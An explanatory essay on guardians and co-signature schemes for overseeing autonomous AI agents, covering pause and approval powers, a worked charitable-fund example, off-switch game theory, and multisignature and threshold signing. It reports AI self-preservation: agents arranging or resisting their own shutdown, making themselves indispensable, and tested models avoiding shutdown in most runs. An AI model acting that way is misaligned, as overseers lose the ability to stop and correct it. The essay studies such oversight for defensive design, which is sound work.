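# Third-party guardians and co-signatures as oversight of autonomous AI agents

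## What is a guardian of an AI agent, and which powers does it hold?

A guardian of an AI agent is an outside party that can pause the agent, or whose signature the agent needs before a large action takes effect. It cannot tell the agent what to do or change the agent's rules. Similar, older safeguards include bank vaults that open only when two employees bring different keys, and cryptocurrency wallets that let the owner's friends freeze an account they cannot spend from. Guardians for AI agents are new, and so far they are mostly proposals and a few prototypes.

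An agent here is an AI system that takes actions over many steps without a person directing each one. It might book freight, trade securities or pay invoices. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey of agents that handle digital money, describes the most powerful and riskiest arrangement for a single agent, in which the agent builds, signs and submits transactions and no human approves individual payments. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and would ordinarily control it. The core rules are the values, goals and standing limits that the agent acts on and that guardians cannot amend. For a company's purchasing agent, they might include a yearly budget and a ban on certain suppliers.

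An AI agent is ordinarily overseen by its principal, the party it acts for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before it commits to anything irreversible or of high value. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, a single human writes the policies, approves whatever the system escalates, and can freeze any agent at any time. A guardian is an outside party that takes over only part of this oversight.

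### The five powers

The powers over an agent that matter here are the power to start an action, to approve it, to pause the agent, to resume it, and to amend its core rules. It is easy to miss that these powers are separate when one person holds all of them.

The power to start an action includes choosing its details, such as which supplier to pay, how much and when. Whoever holds this power directs the agent or does its job for it. The power to approve is narrower, because an approver can refuse a proposed payment but cannot substitute a different one. When an action cannot take effect without an outside party's approval, that approval is a co-signature. Bank supervisors consider it important to separate these two powers. *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the examiners' manual of the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, warns against letting one person dominate a transaction from start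 to finish. For example, a loan officer should not both make a loan and pay out the money.

A pause is a reversible stop on some or all of an agent's actions. It affects only later actions. In *AESP*, for example, a freeze does not recall transactions that the payment network has already granted. Resuming is a separate power because designers can give it to someone other than the guardian who paused the agent. If only that guardian can restart the agent, a lost key may leave it stopped permanently, but if the operator can restart it at will, the guardian has little power to enforce the pause.

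The power to amend outranks the other four because whoever can rewrite the rules can usually reassign those powers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can access a file, one has to check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, a clause that forbids amending an agent's charter protects little if somebody can quietly replace the guardians or update the software that checks their signatures.

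*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) draws similar lines for businesses that deal with unfamiliar agents. Its "Know Your Agent" checks ask separately who operates an agent, what the agent may do, and who can pause it or revoke its authority. Four familiar roles differ in which of the five powers they typically hold:

| Power | Owner | Administrator | Auditor | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start an action | Yes | Yes, within the job | No | No |
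| Approve an action | Yes | Yes, within set limits | No | Yes, for larger actions |
| Pause the agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, within limits |
| Resume the agent | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the design |
| Amend the core rules | Yes | Not by right, often in practice | No | No |

The administrator's column is the least clear-cut, because someone with full technical access to a machine can often edit the rules even without permission to do so. An auditor reads the records and reports on them, usually after the fact, but cannot stop anything. A guardian may hold both approval and pause powers, as in the table, or only one.

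Guardians can only hold actions back, by withholding approval or pausing. This limits the damage a bad guardian can do alone, since it cannot send money anywhere. A single veto is clearly different from directing the agent, but over many decisions the difference becomes less clear, and guardians gain some influence over what the agent does. An agent that keeps proposing grants until its co-signers agree will end up making the grants they like, and co-signers who reject every hospital help decide what the charity is for.

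### From two keys to wallet guardians

The two-person rule, which people often trace to nuclear weapons and the Cold War, was used to ship gold a century earlier, according to Pedersen's (2017) *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories. In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway carried gold coins worth £12,000 on the first leg of a journey from London to Paris. Each safe had two locks with different keys, and the company placed the keys so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Edward Ager, a career criminal, got in anyway. An insider gave him a wax impression of the first key, and he made his own impression of the second key, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

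Pedersen also recounts a failure of two-key safe-deposit boxes that a committee of the American Bankers' Association found in 1904. The committee complained that attendants were taking boxes out and putting them back "handling both keys", at times with the customer out of sight. It blamed the attendants' courtesy or the customers' laziness. Habit, rather than a thief, had turned two-person control into one-person control.

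Banks now call the practice dual control or joint custody. The FDIC manual defines it as two or more people being equally accountable for physically protecting an item, such as reserve cash or unissued traveller's cheques, with each person guarding a separate key, combination or password. If they guard these carefully, no one can get round the control unless the holders collude.

Saltzer and Schroeder introduced the idea to computer security as "separation of privilege", and credited R. Needham with pointing out its relevance in 1973. If a lock needs two keys and different people or organisations hold them, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to expose what the lock protects. Current US government guidance calls the same control dual authorization. Its text, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, adds that organisations should weigh the risk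 of requiring two approvals where safety calls for an immediate response. That is a good reason to require several signatures for spending but only one to stop the agent.

In all these cases, the second key-holder usually works for the same institution as the first, or is the customer. Trust law provides for someone more independent. A trustee manages property for beneficiaries under a deed, and some deeds also name a protector, who is typically neither trustee nor beneficiary and whose consent the trustee needs for certain decisions. If an AI agent took the trustee's place, the protector would be much like a guardian, though the comparison is loose because a protector's powers depend on the deed. Many deeds let the protector dismiss the trustee, and some let the protector amend the trust.

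The word "guardian" is most familiar from cryptocurrency wallets. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key can spend the money, and an owner who loses the key usually loses the money too. In a 2021 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for social recovery wallets, in which one key signs everyday transactions and a majority of several guardians can replace that key if the owner loses it.

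The Argent wallet put guardians to wider use. According to Argent's *A new era for crypto security*, a guardian is an account with the owner's permission to help with limited security actions, and it "never has access to your assets". Payments need guardians' approval unless they go to addresses the owner already trusts. The owner can also open a "trusted session" of one hour, three hours or a year, during which no guardian has to approve anything. For a wallet with three guardians, Argent requires the owner and two guardians to approve a payment, two guardians to recover the wallet, and one to lock it. Argent explains that a lock starts a five-day security period in which the wallet cannot transact, but any guardian, including the one who imposed the lock, can lift it early. A change of guardians takes effect after 36 hours, which gives the owner time to lock the wallet if they did not make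 the change.

Two features of this design do not carry over to AI agents. First, Argent accepts a second device in the owner's drawer as a guardian, which is a sensible defence against theft but involves no outsider. Second, guardians can install a new key for an owner who has lost one, so if enough of them conspire, they can install their own. Argent allows 48 hours to cancel a recovery to protect against this sort of abuse, and Consensys Diligence's *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023), a security audit of the wallet's version for another network, listed the impact of a malicious guardian among the key risks to address. Over an AI agent, the same power would let guardians put a different agent, or themselves, in charge of the money. A guardian of an agent does not have this power, because it would be an indirect form of direction.

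Argent, now called Ready, still relies on guardians for account recovery in its mobile app, according to *Ready Wallet*, a listing on the Ethereum project's website reviewed in September 2025. *ERC-7093* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common interface that would let wallets accept many types of guardians, each with its own way of proving identity.

### What designs for AI agents call a guardian

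The prototype with the closest name is *Guardian*, a wallet for AI agents that splits its signing key into three shares. The agent holds one, a "governor" that checks each payment against a policy holds another, and a human "sovereign" holds the third. Any two can sign together (threshold cryptography lets them do so without assembling the whole key), and each pair has a different authority. The governor and the human can therefore move money without the agent, so together they can start an action, which a guardian in the strict sense cannot do. The tests measured speed, with a median of 1.1 seconds to sign when everything ran on one machine, but not whether a human co-signer would catch a bad payment.

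Other proposals give outsiders far more power. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins et al., 2024) proposes a scheme in which developers, regulators, auditors and civil society groups vote on whether high-risk agents may operate, and automated contracts can freeze an agent's deployment or modify its operating parameters. Outsiders who can do this share the power to amend, and they resemble a regulator more than a guardian.

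The phrase "guardian agent" adds to the confusion because it commonly means an AI system that monitors other AI systems for the same owner. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, has a "Guardian" module of a related kind. It freezes an agent whose reasoning strays more than two standard deviations from its mandate, and by default it caps each agent at 40 tool uses per task. Humans set the thresholds. A monitor that belongs to the system it watches is not a third party, and an owner who can switch it off has given up no control. Such a monitor can still be useful, and an outside guardian might well run one of its own.

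### A charitable fund with three guardians

Suppose that an agent runs a $1,000,000 charitable fund under a fixed charter, which serves as its core rules. The terms are these:

- The agent pays up to $10,000 alone.
- A larger payment needs the agent's signature and those of two of three guardians, and then waits 24 hours.
- Any one guardian can pause the agent for 72 hours. A longer pause needs two.
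- No guardian can start a payment or amend the charter.

Suppose the agent decides to give $60,000 to a rural clinic. It signs the payment and sends it to its three guardians, and two of them also sign. This meets the two-of-three threshold. In general, an m-of-n threshold requires any m of n named parties to agree. The payment then waits 24 hours under a time lock, a fixed delay between the approval of an action and its execution. After that, the enforcement point releases the money. This component is outside the agent's control and carries out an action only if the required approvals are present and no pause is in force.

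Under the terms above, the agent's signature is required separately from the threshold, so the guardians cannot send anything the agent has not signed. Under a plain 3-of-4 rule, with the agent as one of the four signers, the three guardians could empty the fund without the agent's signature.

A single guardian can delay a payment but cannot block it. A guardian who notices a problem during the 24-hour time lock can always hold the money back by pausing the agent for 72 hours, but needs a second guardian's agreement to stop it for longer. Blocking a payment by refusing to sign also takes two guardians, because if only one refuses, the other two can still approve it.

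The terms also set no limit on the number of small payments, so a hundred payments of $10,000 would spend the whole fund without a co-signature, and only a pause could interrupt them.

A missed harm is a harmful action that a guardian approves or fails to stop. This happens if two guardians sign for a clinic that turns out to be a sham and nobody pauses the agent in time. A false veto is a good action that a guardian refuses or stops, as when two guardians refuse the real clinic. Compromise is when an attacker gains the use of a guardian's key, device or judgement. Collusion is when guardians secretly agree with each other, the operator or the agent to misuse or withhold their powers.

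Guardians may also stop responding. Under the fund's terms, the agent can then still make small payments but not large ones. Adding a heartbeat, a permission that lapses unless someone renews it at intervals, would make the agent stop altogether when no one responds. These controls work only while every payment must go through the enforcement point. A self-sovereign agent holds its own keys and pays its own running costs, so no person can readily stop it. It could spend the million dollars without asking the guardians.

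## Why let outsiders stop an agent but not change its values?

When an agent misbehaves, the obvious remedy is to let its operator correct anything about it, including its values. AI safety researchers call an agent that accepts such correction "corrigible". According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), such an agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should tend to repair it or at least tell its programmers. Any new agents it builds must also be corrigible.

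The agent that runs the charitable fund doesn't meet this standard, because its guardians can stop it for a while but nobody can change its charter. That is a lot to give up, given that Soares and colleagues thought failing to achieve corrigibility was reason enough to abandon a project.

### Full control, no control, or a stop

The case for full control starts from human error. Soares and colleagues argue that the more complex an agent's goals become, the less likely programmers are to specify them perfectly on the first try. They cite an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers, which met the specification but wasn't what the researchers intended. If the fund's charter had a loophole of this kind, an operator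 with full control could close it the same day it was found.

Full control over an agent works as well for a dishonest operator, or a thief with the operator's password, as for an honest one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes corrigibility as an "amoral" target, meaning that a system should stay open to correction, shutdown and modification without anyone having to specify all of human value first. How the agent behaves then depends on who corrects it.

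At the other extreme, nobody can intervene. Donors might like this, because no one could bribe or threaten the operator into changing the charter. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a related idea, an agent that shuts down whenever its overseer's values call for it, whether or not anyone asks. Such an agent can do good without supervision, but it can also override the person it serves. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does that instead of what the user said. A user who simply wanted to be obeyed is worse off, and if the agent has the values wrong, the user has no remedy.

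Guardians sit between these extremes.

### Why stop short of a rewrite?

Anyone who can change an agent's values can use it for their own ends. An attacker who takes over the guardians' vetoes can hold up the fund's grants, but one who can amend the charter can make himself the only beneficiary, and the agent will then pay him. Even Carey and Everitt, who want humans to keep control, accept that some users will make harmful requests and that designers must limit how much control those users have.

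The power to change an agent's values is also open to objection even in good hands. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it is never used. Rost applies this test to a hypothetical superintelligent governor, but it also fits an agent's operator. A clinic that lives on the fund's grants is unfree in this sense if someone can rewrite the fund's charter at will, however kind that person has been so far. Guardians have some of this power too, since they can deny the clinic a grant, but they cannot make the fund work against it. Rost also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency overrides tend to become normal and to expand, which is a reason to limit what an override can do rather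 than rely on its holders to use it sparingly.

Stopping an agent is usually easier to reverse than rewriting its values. When a 72-hour pause ends, the fund's agent has the same charter and the same pending grants as before. To reverse a rewrite, someone has to notice it, know what the old rules were, have the authority to restore them, and then deal with everything the agent did in the meantime. A stop is also easier to notice, because a rewritten agent keeps working.

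Stopping an agent is usually easier to undo than changing it, but not always. An operator can easily restore an old spending limit, while a clinic that closes because a pause held up its payroll may never reopen. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal comes while it is operating heavy machinery on a building site.

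One recent argument for using guardians, rather than putting everything into the core rules, is mathematical. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. Programs must never open a certain safe. The assistant submits a program that works on a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution, so the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that could certify every safe program, with evidence that a machine can check in finite time, could therefore also certify, for every computation that runs forever, that it never stops. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules this out. One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above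 two is the sum of two primes, so certifying the program as safe would settle the conjecture.

The theorem is a weaker argument for guardians than it might seem. It concerns the worst case, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. The rule in the example is also perfectly clear, so the theorem does not address situations the drafters failed to foresee. Guardians face the same limit, because a person cannot certify something that no finite evidence can establish, however much they read.

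The more practical argument is that whoever drafts a charter today cannot know which clinic will turn out to be a sham in three years, so somebody has to look at the case when it comes up. One useful point from Pérez-Acle's proof is that watching a program will eventually catch any breach of a "never" rule, but can never establish that the program won't break the rule later. A guardian who sees a breach can pause the agent before the next one. When a harm can't be undone, somebody has to check before the agent acts, which is the purpose of a co-signature.

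### How much is a veto worth?

A guardian also makes mistakes, so a veto can do more harm than good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a simple way to work out whether it does. In the game, a robot moves first and can act at once without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action's value to the human may be positive or negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot is trying to do what is best for the human but is unsure what the action is worth.

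Now put an agent in the robot's place and a guardian in the human's. Suppose that a proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If the agent acts alone, the expected value is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = 4

A perfect guardian approves every good action and refuses every harmful one. The harmful case then contributes 0 instead of −5, and the expected value rises to 9.

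Real guardians err in both directions. Let a be the false-veto rate, the share of good actions that the guardian refuses, and b the missed-harm rate, the share of harmful actions that the guardian approves. The expected value of deferring becomes:

0.9 × (1 − a) × 10 − 0.1 × b × 50 = 9(1 − a) − 5b

Deferring beats acting alone when this is more than 4, that is, when 9a + 5b is less than 5. In other words, the 5(1 − b) that the guardian saves by catching harms must be larger than the 9a it loses by blocking good actions.

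| Guardian | a | b | Expected value | Compared with acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 9 | +5 |
| Catches most harms | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6.1 | +2.1 |
| Misses most harms | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −2 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

A guardian does not have to be very good to be useful here. One who catches every harm could refuse more than half of the good actions and still be worth having, because one disaster cancels the benefit of five good actions. A guardian who approves everything adds nothing, though people may feel safer than they are. A guardian who misses most harms and occasionally refuses a good action is worse than none, because those refusals lose more good than the few catches prevent harm.

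The result depends heavily on how common harmful actions are. If only one action in a hundred is harmful, acting alone is worth 9.4, and the guardian with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, who helped before, lowers this to about 8.7. Even a guardian who caught every harm would be worth consulting only if they refused fewer than about 5% of good actions. This is a good reason to require co-signatures only for actions that are unusually risky or large, as the fund does with payments above $10,000.

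Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a rational human blocks an action exactly when it would do harm, waiting for that person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either way. If the person can err, the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the person's unreliability. In their example, an autonomous car is driving a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too sure of what the human wants, and knows that the human errs, has less reason to defer, while one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use.

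The game makes two assumptions that are more favourable than real life. It ignores the guardian's time and any 24-hour wait, which a designer would have to subtract from the benefit of asking. It also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make any goal accept updates, calls building such a robot a difficult open problem. An enforcement point partly avoids this problem by forcing the agent to ask. The calculation still matters to the system's designer, because an agent with a bad guardian does worse and has a reason to look for a way to bypass the guardian. The values of a and b in practice have to be measured, which a later section discusses.

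### When the agent knows more than the guardian

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, but guardians will rarely be in that position. The fund's agent may have read thousands of pages about a clinic before sending its guardians a one-page summary. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side knows something the other does not.

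In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

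| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a human on version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from saying yes and refuses, while a human on version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asks only about modern code, which could crash the computer. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. So an assistant whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational human does better by sometimes not asking.

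If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, the human would agree only in the two good cases, and asking would be worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. They also found cases where giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the assistant defer less often when both play optimally.

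These results concern idealised players and are not tests of deployed agents. They suggest that a co-signature is most useful when the agent must submit supporting evidence with its request. They also suggest exempting actions whose worst outcome is mild, as the assistant does with legacy code.

### Why an agent might avoid a stop, or seek one

An agent can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worked on both off-switch papers, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so an agent that picks whichever action best serves its goals has a reason to prevent others from stopping it.

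Soares and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by adjusting the score the agent gets for shutting down when someone presses the button. A score that is too low gives the agent a reason to keep people away from the button, while one that is too high gives it a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. They then tried setting the score equal to what the agent would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button, which is meant to make it indifferent to whether anyone does.

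That fix failed because it can give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent earns 10, so the compensation for a press is also 10. The agent now expects 10 however the coin lands. The scheme also gives the agent no reason to make even a small effort to ensure that any new agents it builds will obey a shutdown.

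Thornley (2024) argues in *The shutdown problem* that the problem extends beyond these scoring schemes. In his main setting, as Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways and that it cares about results rather than about whether it interfered with the button. An agent that expects to do better running will then try to prevent a press, and one that expects to do better shut down will try to cause one. Only an agent with no preference between the two will leave the button alone. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Thornley adds that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button, which matters for an agent managing a fund meant to last for decades.

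Thorstad doubts that this makes dangerous agents hard to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when he asks. A request to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that cares at all about what people want may prefer to comply. This is essentially the argument of the off-switch game, and it applies only to agents with at least some regard for people.

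The evidence from real AI systems is mixed. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three leading models they tested, which suggests that much of it came from unclear instructions. The three most resistant models all date from 2025, and nothing harmful depended on the shutdown.

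Some newer designs try to make agents willing to be stopped. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference to humans and keeping the off switch available above the agent's task, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in a grid world to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up the benefits of running longer, which can be arbitrarily large.

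An agent that obeys every order to stop can still make people reluctant to give one. Carey and Everitt ask for three things: the agent shuts down when told to, it ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed, and shutting it down at any time leaves people no worse off than some acceptable baseline. They added the last requirement because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable. If the fund's agent paid its clinics' wages daily from its own account, any pause would leave nurses unpaid, and sensible guardians would hesitate to order one. To prevent this, the core rules could require the agent to pay each clinic a month in advance.

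### When a veto becomes a bargaining chip

A guardian is supposed to refuse bad actions, but can also refuse a good one to get something else. Political scientists have studied this problem in legislatures and coalition governments. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis used that term for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. He argued that the more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes they will all accept. He also stressed the advantage of the agenda setter, who chooses among the proposals the others would accept.

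The agent sets the agenda in the fund because only it can propose a payment. If the guardians could only answer yes or no to a single proposal, the agent would propose the grant it rated highest among those they would sign. The guardians gain influence when the agent can make another proposal after a refusal. Suppose the agent rates a grant to the rural clinic at 10, the same grant to a city hospital at 6, and no grant at 0. Two guardians refuse the clinic grant and say they would sign for the hospital. If the agent takes the best option still available, it proposes the hospital grant. The guardians have then directed $60,000 even though they cannot propose a payment.

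An independent guardian has a strong negotiating position. With no stake in the fund, they lose nothing if a good grant falls through, so they can wait.

The agent could adopt a rule of never changing a proposal in response to a refusal. Threats would then gain nothing, and guardians might stop making them. But the agent would also ignore the information that makes guardians useful, since it can't always tell honest advice from a demand. In the off-switch game, a refusal is evidence that the action is bad. Similarly, two guardians who prefer the hospital may know something about the clinic that the agent doesn't.

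Designers can reduce the problem but not solve it. They can require guardians to give a written reason for each refusal, based on the charter and visible to the donors, and forbid them to name a preferred alternative. The fund's two-of-three rule also helps, because a lone guardian has little leverage unless a payment is urgent. If all three had to sign, each could demand something in return for signing.

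The objection is therefore partly right, and it grows stronger the more often the agent needs signatures. But guardians cannot make the agent propose a grant outside its charter, which someone with the power to rewrite the charter could do.

### What if the core rules are bad?

The more serious objection is that pausing an agent cannot fix bad core rules. Suppose the charter tells the agent to fund whichever clinics report treating the most patients, and clinics learn to inflate their numbers. Every proposal would follow the rules, but most proposals would be harmful. The guardians could refuse these one at a time or pause the agent, but it would propose the same sort of grant when it resumed.

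A veto has limited value in this situation. If the earlier odds are reversed, so that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.1 and −50 with probability 0.9, acting alone is worth 1 − 45 = −44. The guardian with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 reduces the loss from 44 to 17.1, but stopping the agent for good would reduce it to 0. Even a perfect guardian raises the value only to 1, compared with 4 for the same agent under good rules with no guardian, because a veto can block bad proposals but can't supply better ones.

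One reply is that a long stop at least limits the damage and gives people time to decide what to do. Carey and Everitt note that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down. That helps only if someone has the authority to make the corrections. Under the fund's terms nobody does, so the money would sit there indefinitely.

Another reply is to give someone the power to shut the agent down permanently. Rost argues that any artificial agent in a governing role should answer to identifiable human institutions with the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement. For the fund, the charter could name a successor charity in advance and let the guardians, with a court's agreement, wind up the agent and transfer the money. The guardians could not then choose the recipient, but they would have an incentive to dissolve the fund if they had ties to the successor, so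 the successor needs to be chosen carefully.

A designer could also allow amendments but make them slow and public. The operator might propose a change, wait 90 days, and need the guardians' signatures before it took effect. The guardians still could not write the rules themselves. Without fixed core rules, however, some of the danger of capture returns, because an operator and a majority of guardians acting together could rewrite any rule.

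The best choice depends on how likely the rules are to be wrong and how much harm they could do before anyone noticed. A narrow charter with a set budget, such as one to pay for vaccines in one district until the money runs out, can reasonably stay fixed, because the possible harm is limited and stopping the agent leaves most of the money unspent. An agent with broad goals and no end date is a poor candidate for fixed rules, because its designers are more likely to have made a mistake that nobody will be able to correct.

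Outside restraint may also fail. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist its creators but lacks the means, because a capable enough agent may find a way around limits that looked solid. Fixing the agent's core rules removes one source of conflict, since nobody can try to rewrite them and the agent has no such attempt to resist. But an agent with bad rules would still have a reason to get past its guardians, and whether it could depends on who controls its keys and money.

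## How does a co-signature requirement work?

A guardian's refusal to sign stops a payment only if the agent has no other way to send the money. In the charitable fund, the agent can only send requests to the enforcement point, which controls the account. Suppose the agent wants to give a rural clinic $50,000 to build a cold store for vaccines. The amount is above $10,000, so the payment needs signatures from the agent and two of the three guardians, followed by a 24-hour wait.

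### One payment from proposal to execution

At 9 a.m. on Monday the agent writes a payment request:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| From | The fund's main account |
| To | The clinic's account, with its full number |
| Amount | $50,000 |
| Purpose | Cold store for vaccines |
| Request number | 212 |
| Valid until | 9 a.m. next Monday |

Software reduces this request to a hash, a short string that is always the same for the same request but completely different if one digit of the amount changes. The agent signs the hash with its private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and belongs to that hash, but cannot use the public key to forge a signature.

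The agent sends the request to the guardians along with its evidence, such as the clinic's registration and a builder's quote. Each guardian has an approval app that the agent cannot alter. The app recalculates the hash from the request and displays the payee, amount and purpose. One guardian signs at 11 a.m. Another calls the clinic first and signs at 4 p.m. The third is on holiday and never replies, but two signatures are enough.

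The enforcement point then checks that:

1. the agent and two different guardians have signed;
2. both guardians are on the current list;
3. all three signatures match the hash of this request;
4. the request has not expired, and nobody has used number 212 before;
5. no pause is in force.

If any check fails, the money stays where it is. If they all pass, the 24-hour time lock starts, which gives people a chance to catch a mistake. At 4 p.m. on Tuesday, the enforcement point checks again for a pause or an expired request. If it finds neither, it sends the money and marks number 212 as used.

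A request's expiry date has to allow for delays. A week leaves room for the time lock and a 72-hour pause. If the request expired after two days, one guardian's pause would outlast it, and everyone would have to sign again.

A co-signature requirement can be enforced by a smart contract that counts separate signatures, a single key split into shares among the signers, or a server that holds the credentials. These options differ mainly in who could bypass the requirement.

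### Separate signatures and a smart contract

In a multisignature account, each signer has a separate key and a smart contract counts the signatures. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Safe, a multisignature account for Ethereum, stores a list of owners and a threshold. When someone submits a transaction, the contract calculates its hash and checks that the signatures are valid, come from current owners and meet the threshold. It then executes or rejects the transaction. The signatures must be in order of the owners' addresses, which makes it easy to detect an owner signing twice. Each transaction also has its own number, called a nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old approval, according to the contract's source code.

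Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* shows how to make an AI agent one of an account's signers. The agent signs a proposed transaction, and the human signers approve and execute it from a queue in their wallet app. The guide recommends a threshold of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7, so that the account still works if someone loses a key. An attacker cannot empty the account just by persuading the agent to sign a bad payment. However, collecting approvals can take minutes or hours.

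The signers in the guide's 2-of-3 example are the agent and two humans, and any two can approve a payment, so the humans can spend the money without the agent. That suits an owner who wants to stay in charge, but guardians should not be able to start a payment. One solution is to nest two accounts. Three guardians own a 2-of-3 account, and the money sits in a 2-of-2 account owned by the agent and the guardians' account. This is possible because Safe accepts signatures from contracts as well as from people. A payment would then need the agent and any two guardians.

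Even with nesting, the owners can still change the rule. In a Safe, owners who meet the threshold can change the owners and the threshold, so two guardians could replace the third. Together with the agent, they could rewrite the rules of the main account. To prevent this, the designer could add a guard, a contract that checks transactions before and after they run, and have it reject any such change.

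The agent also needs a way to make small payments alone. Safe lets owners give an agent a spending limit through an extension called a module. Modules can move money without the owners' signatures, so a mistake in one could expose the whole account. The time lock also needs extra code, because the basic contract executes a transaction as soon as it has enough signatures.

### One key in several shares

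Threshold signing uses a single private key, but nobody holds all of it. It builds on secret sharing, which is easy to follow with small numbers. Suppose the secret is 7. Pick a random slope, say 3, and draw the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, doing all arithmetic modulo 17 (keep only the remainder after dividing by 17). The shares are the line's values at 1, 2 and 3:

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13, f(3) = 16

Two points determine a line, so any two shares recover its value at 0, which is the secret:

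- Shares 1 and 2: 2 × 10 − 13 = 7
- Shares 1 and 3: (3 × 10 − 16) / 2 = 7
- Shares 2 and 3: 3 × 13 − 2 × 16 = 7

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who knows only that f(1) = 10 can draw a line from each of the 17 possible secrets through that point, and all 17 lines are equally likely. Real keys work the same way, with numbers up to 78 digits long.

With secret sharing alone, someone has to reassemble the key to sign anything, and whoever does so could keep a copy. Threshold signing never reassembles the key. Each holder does a calculation with their own share, and only the results are combined.

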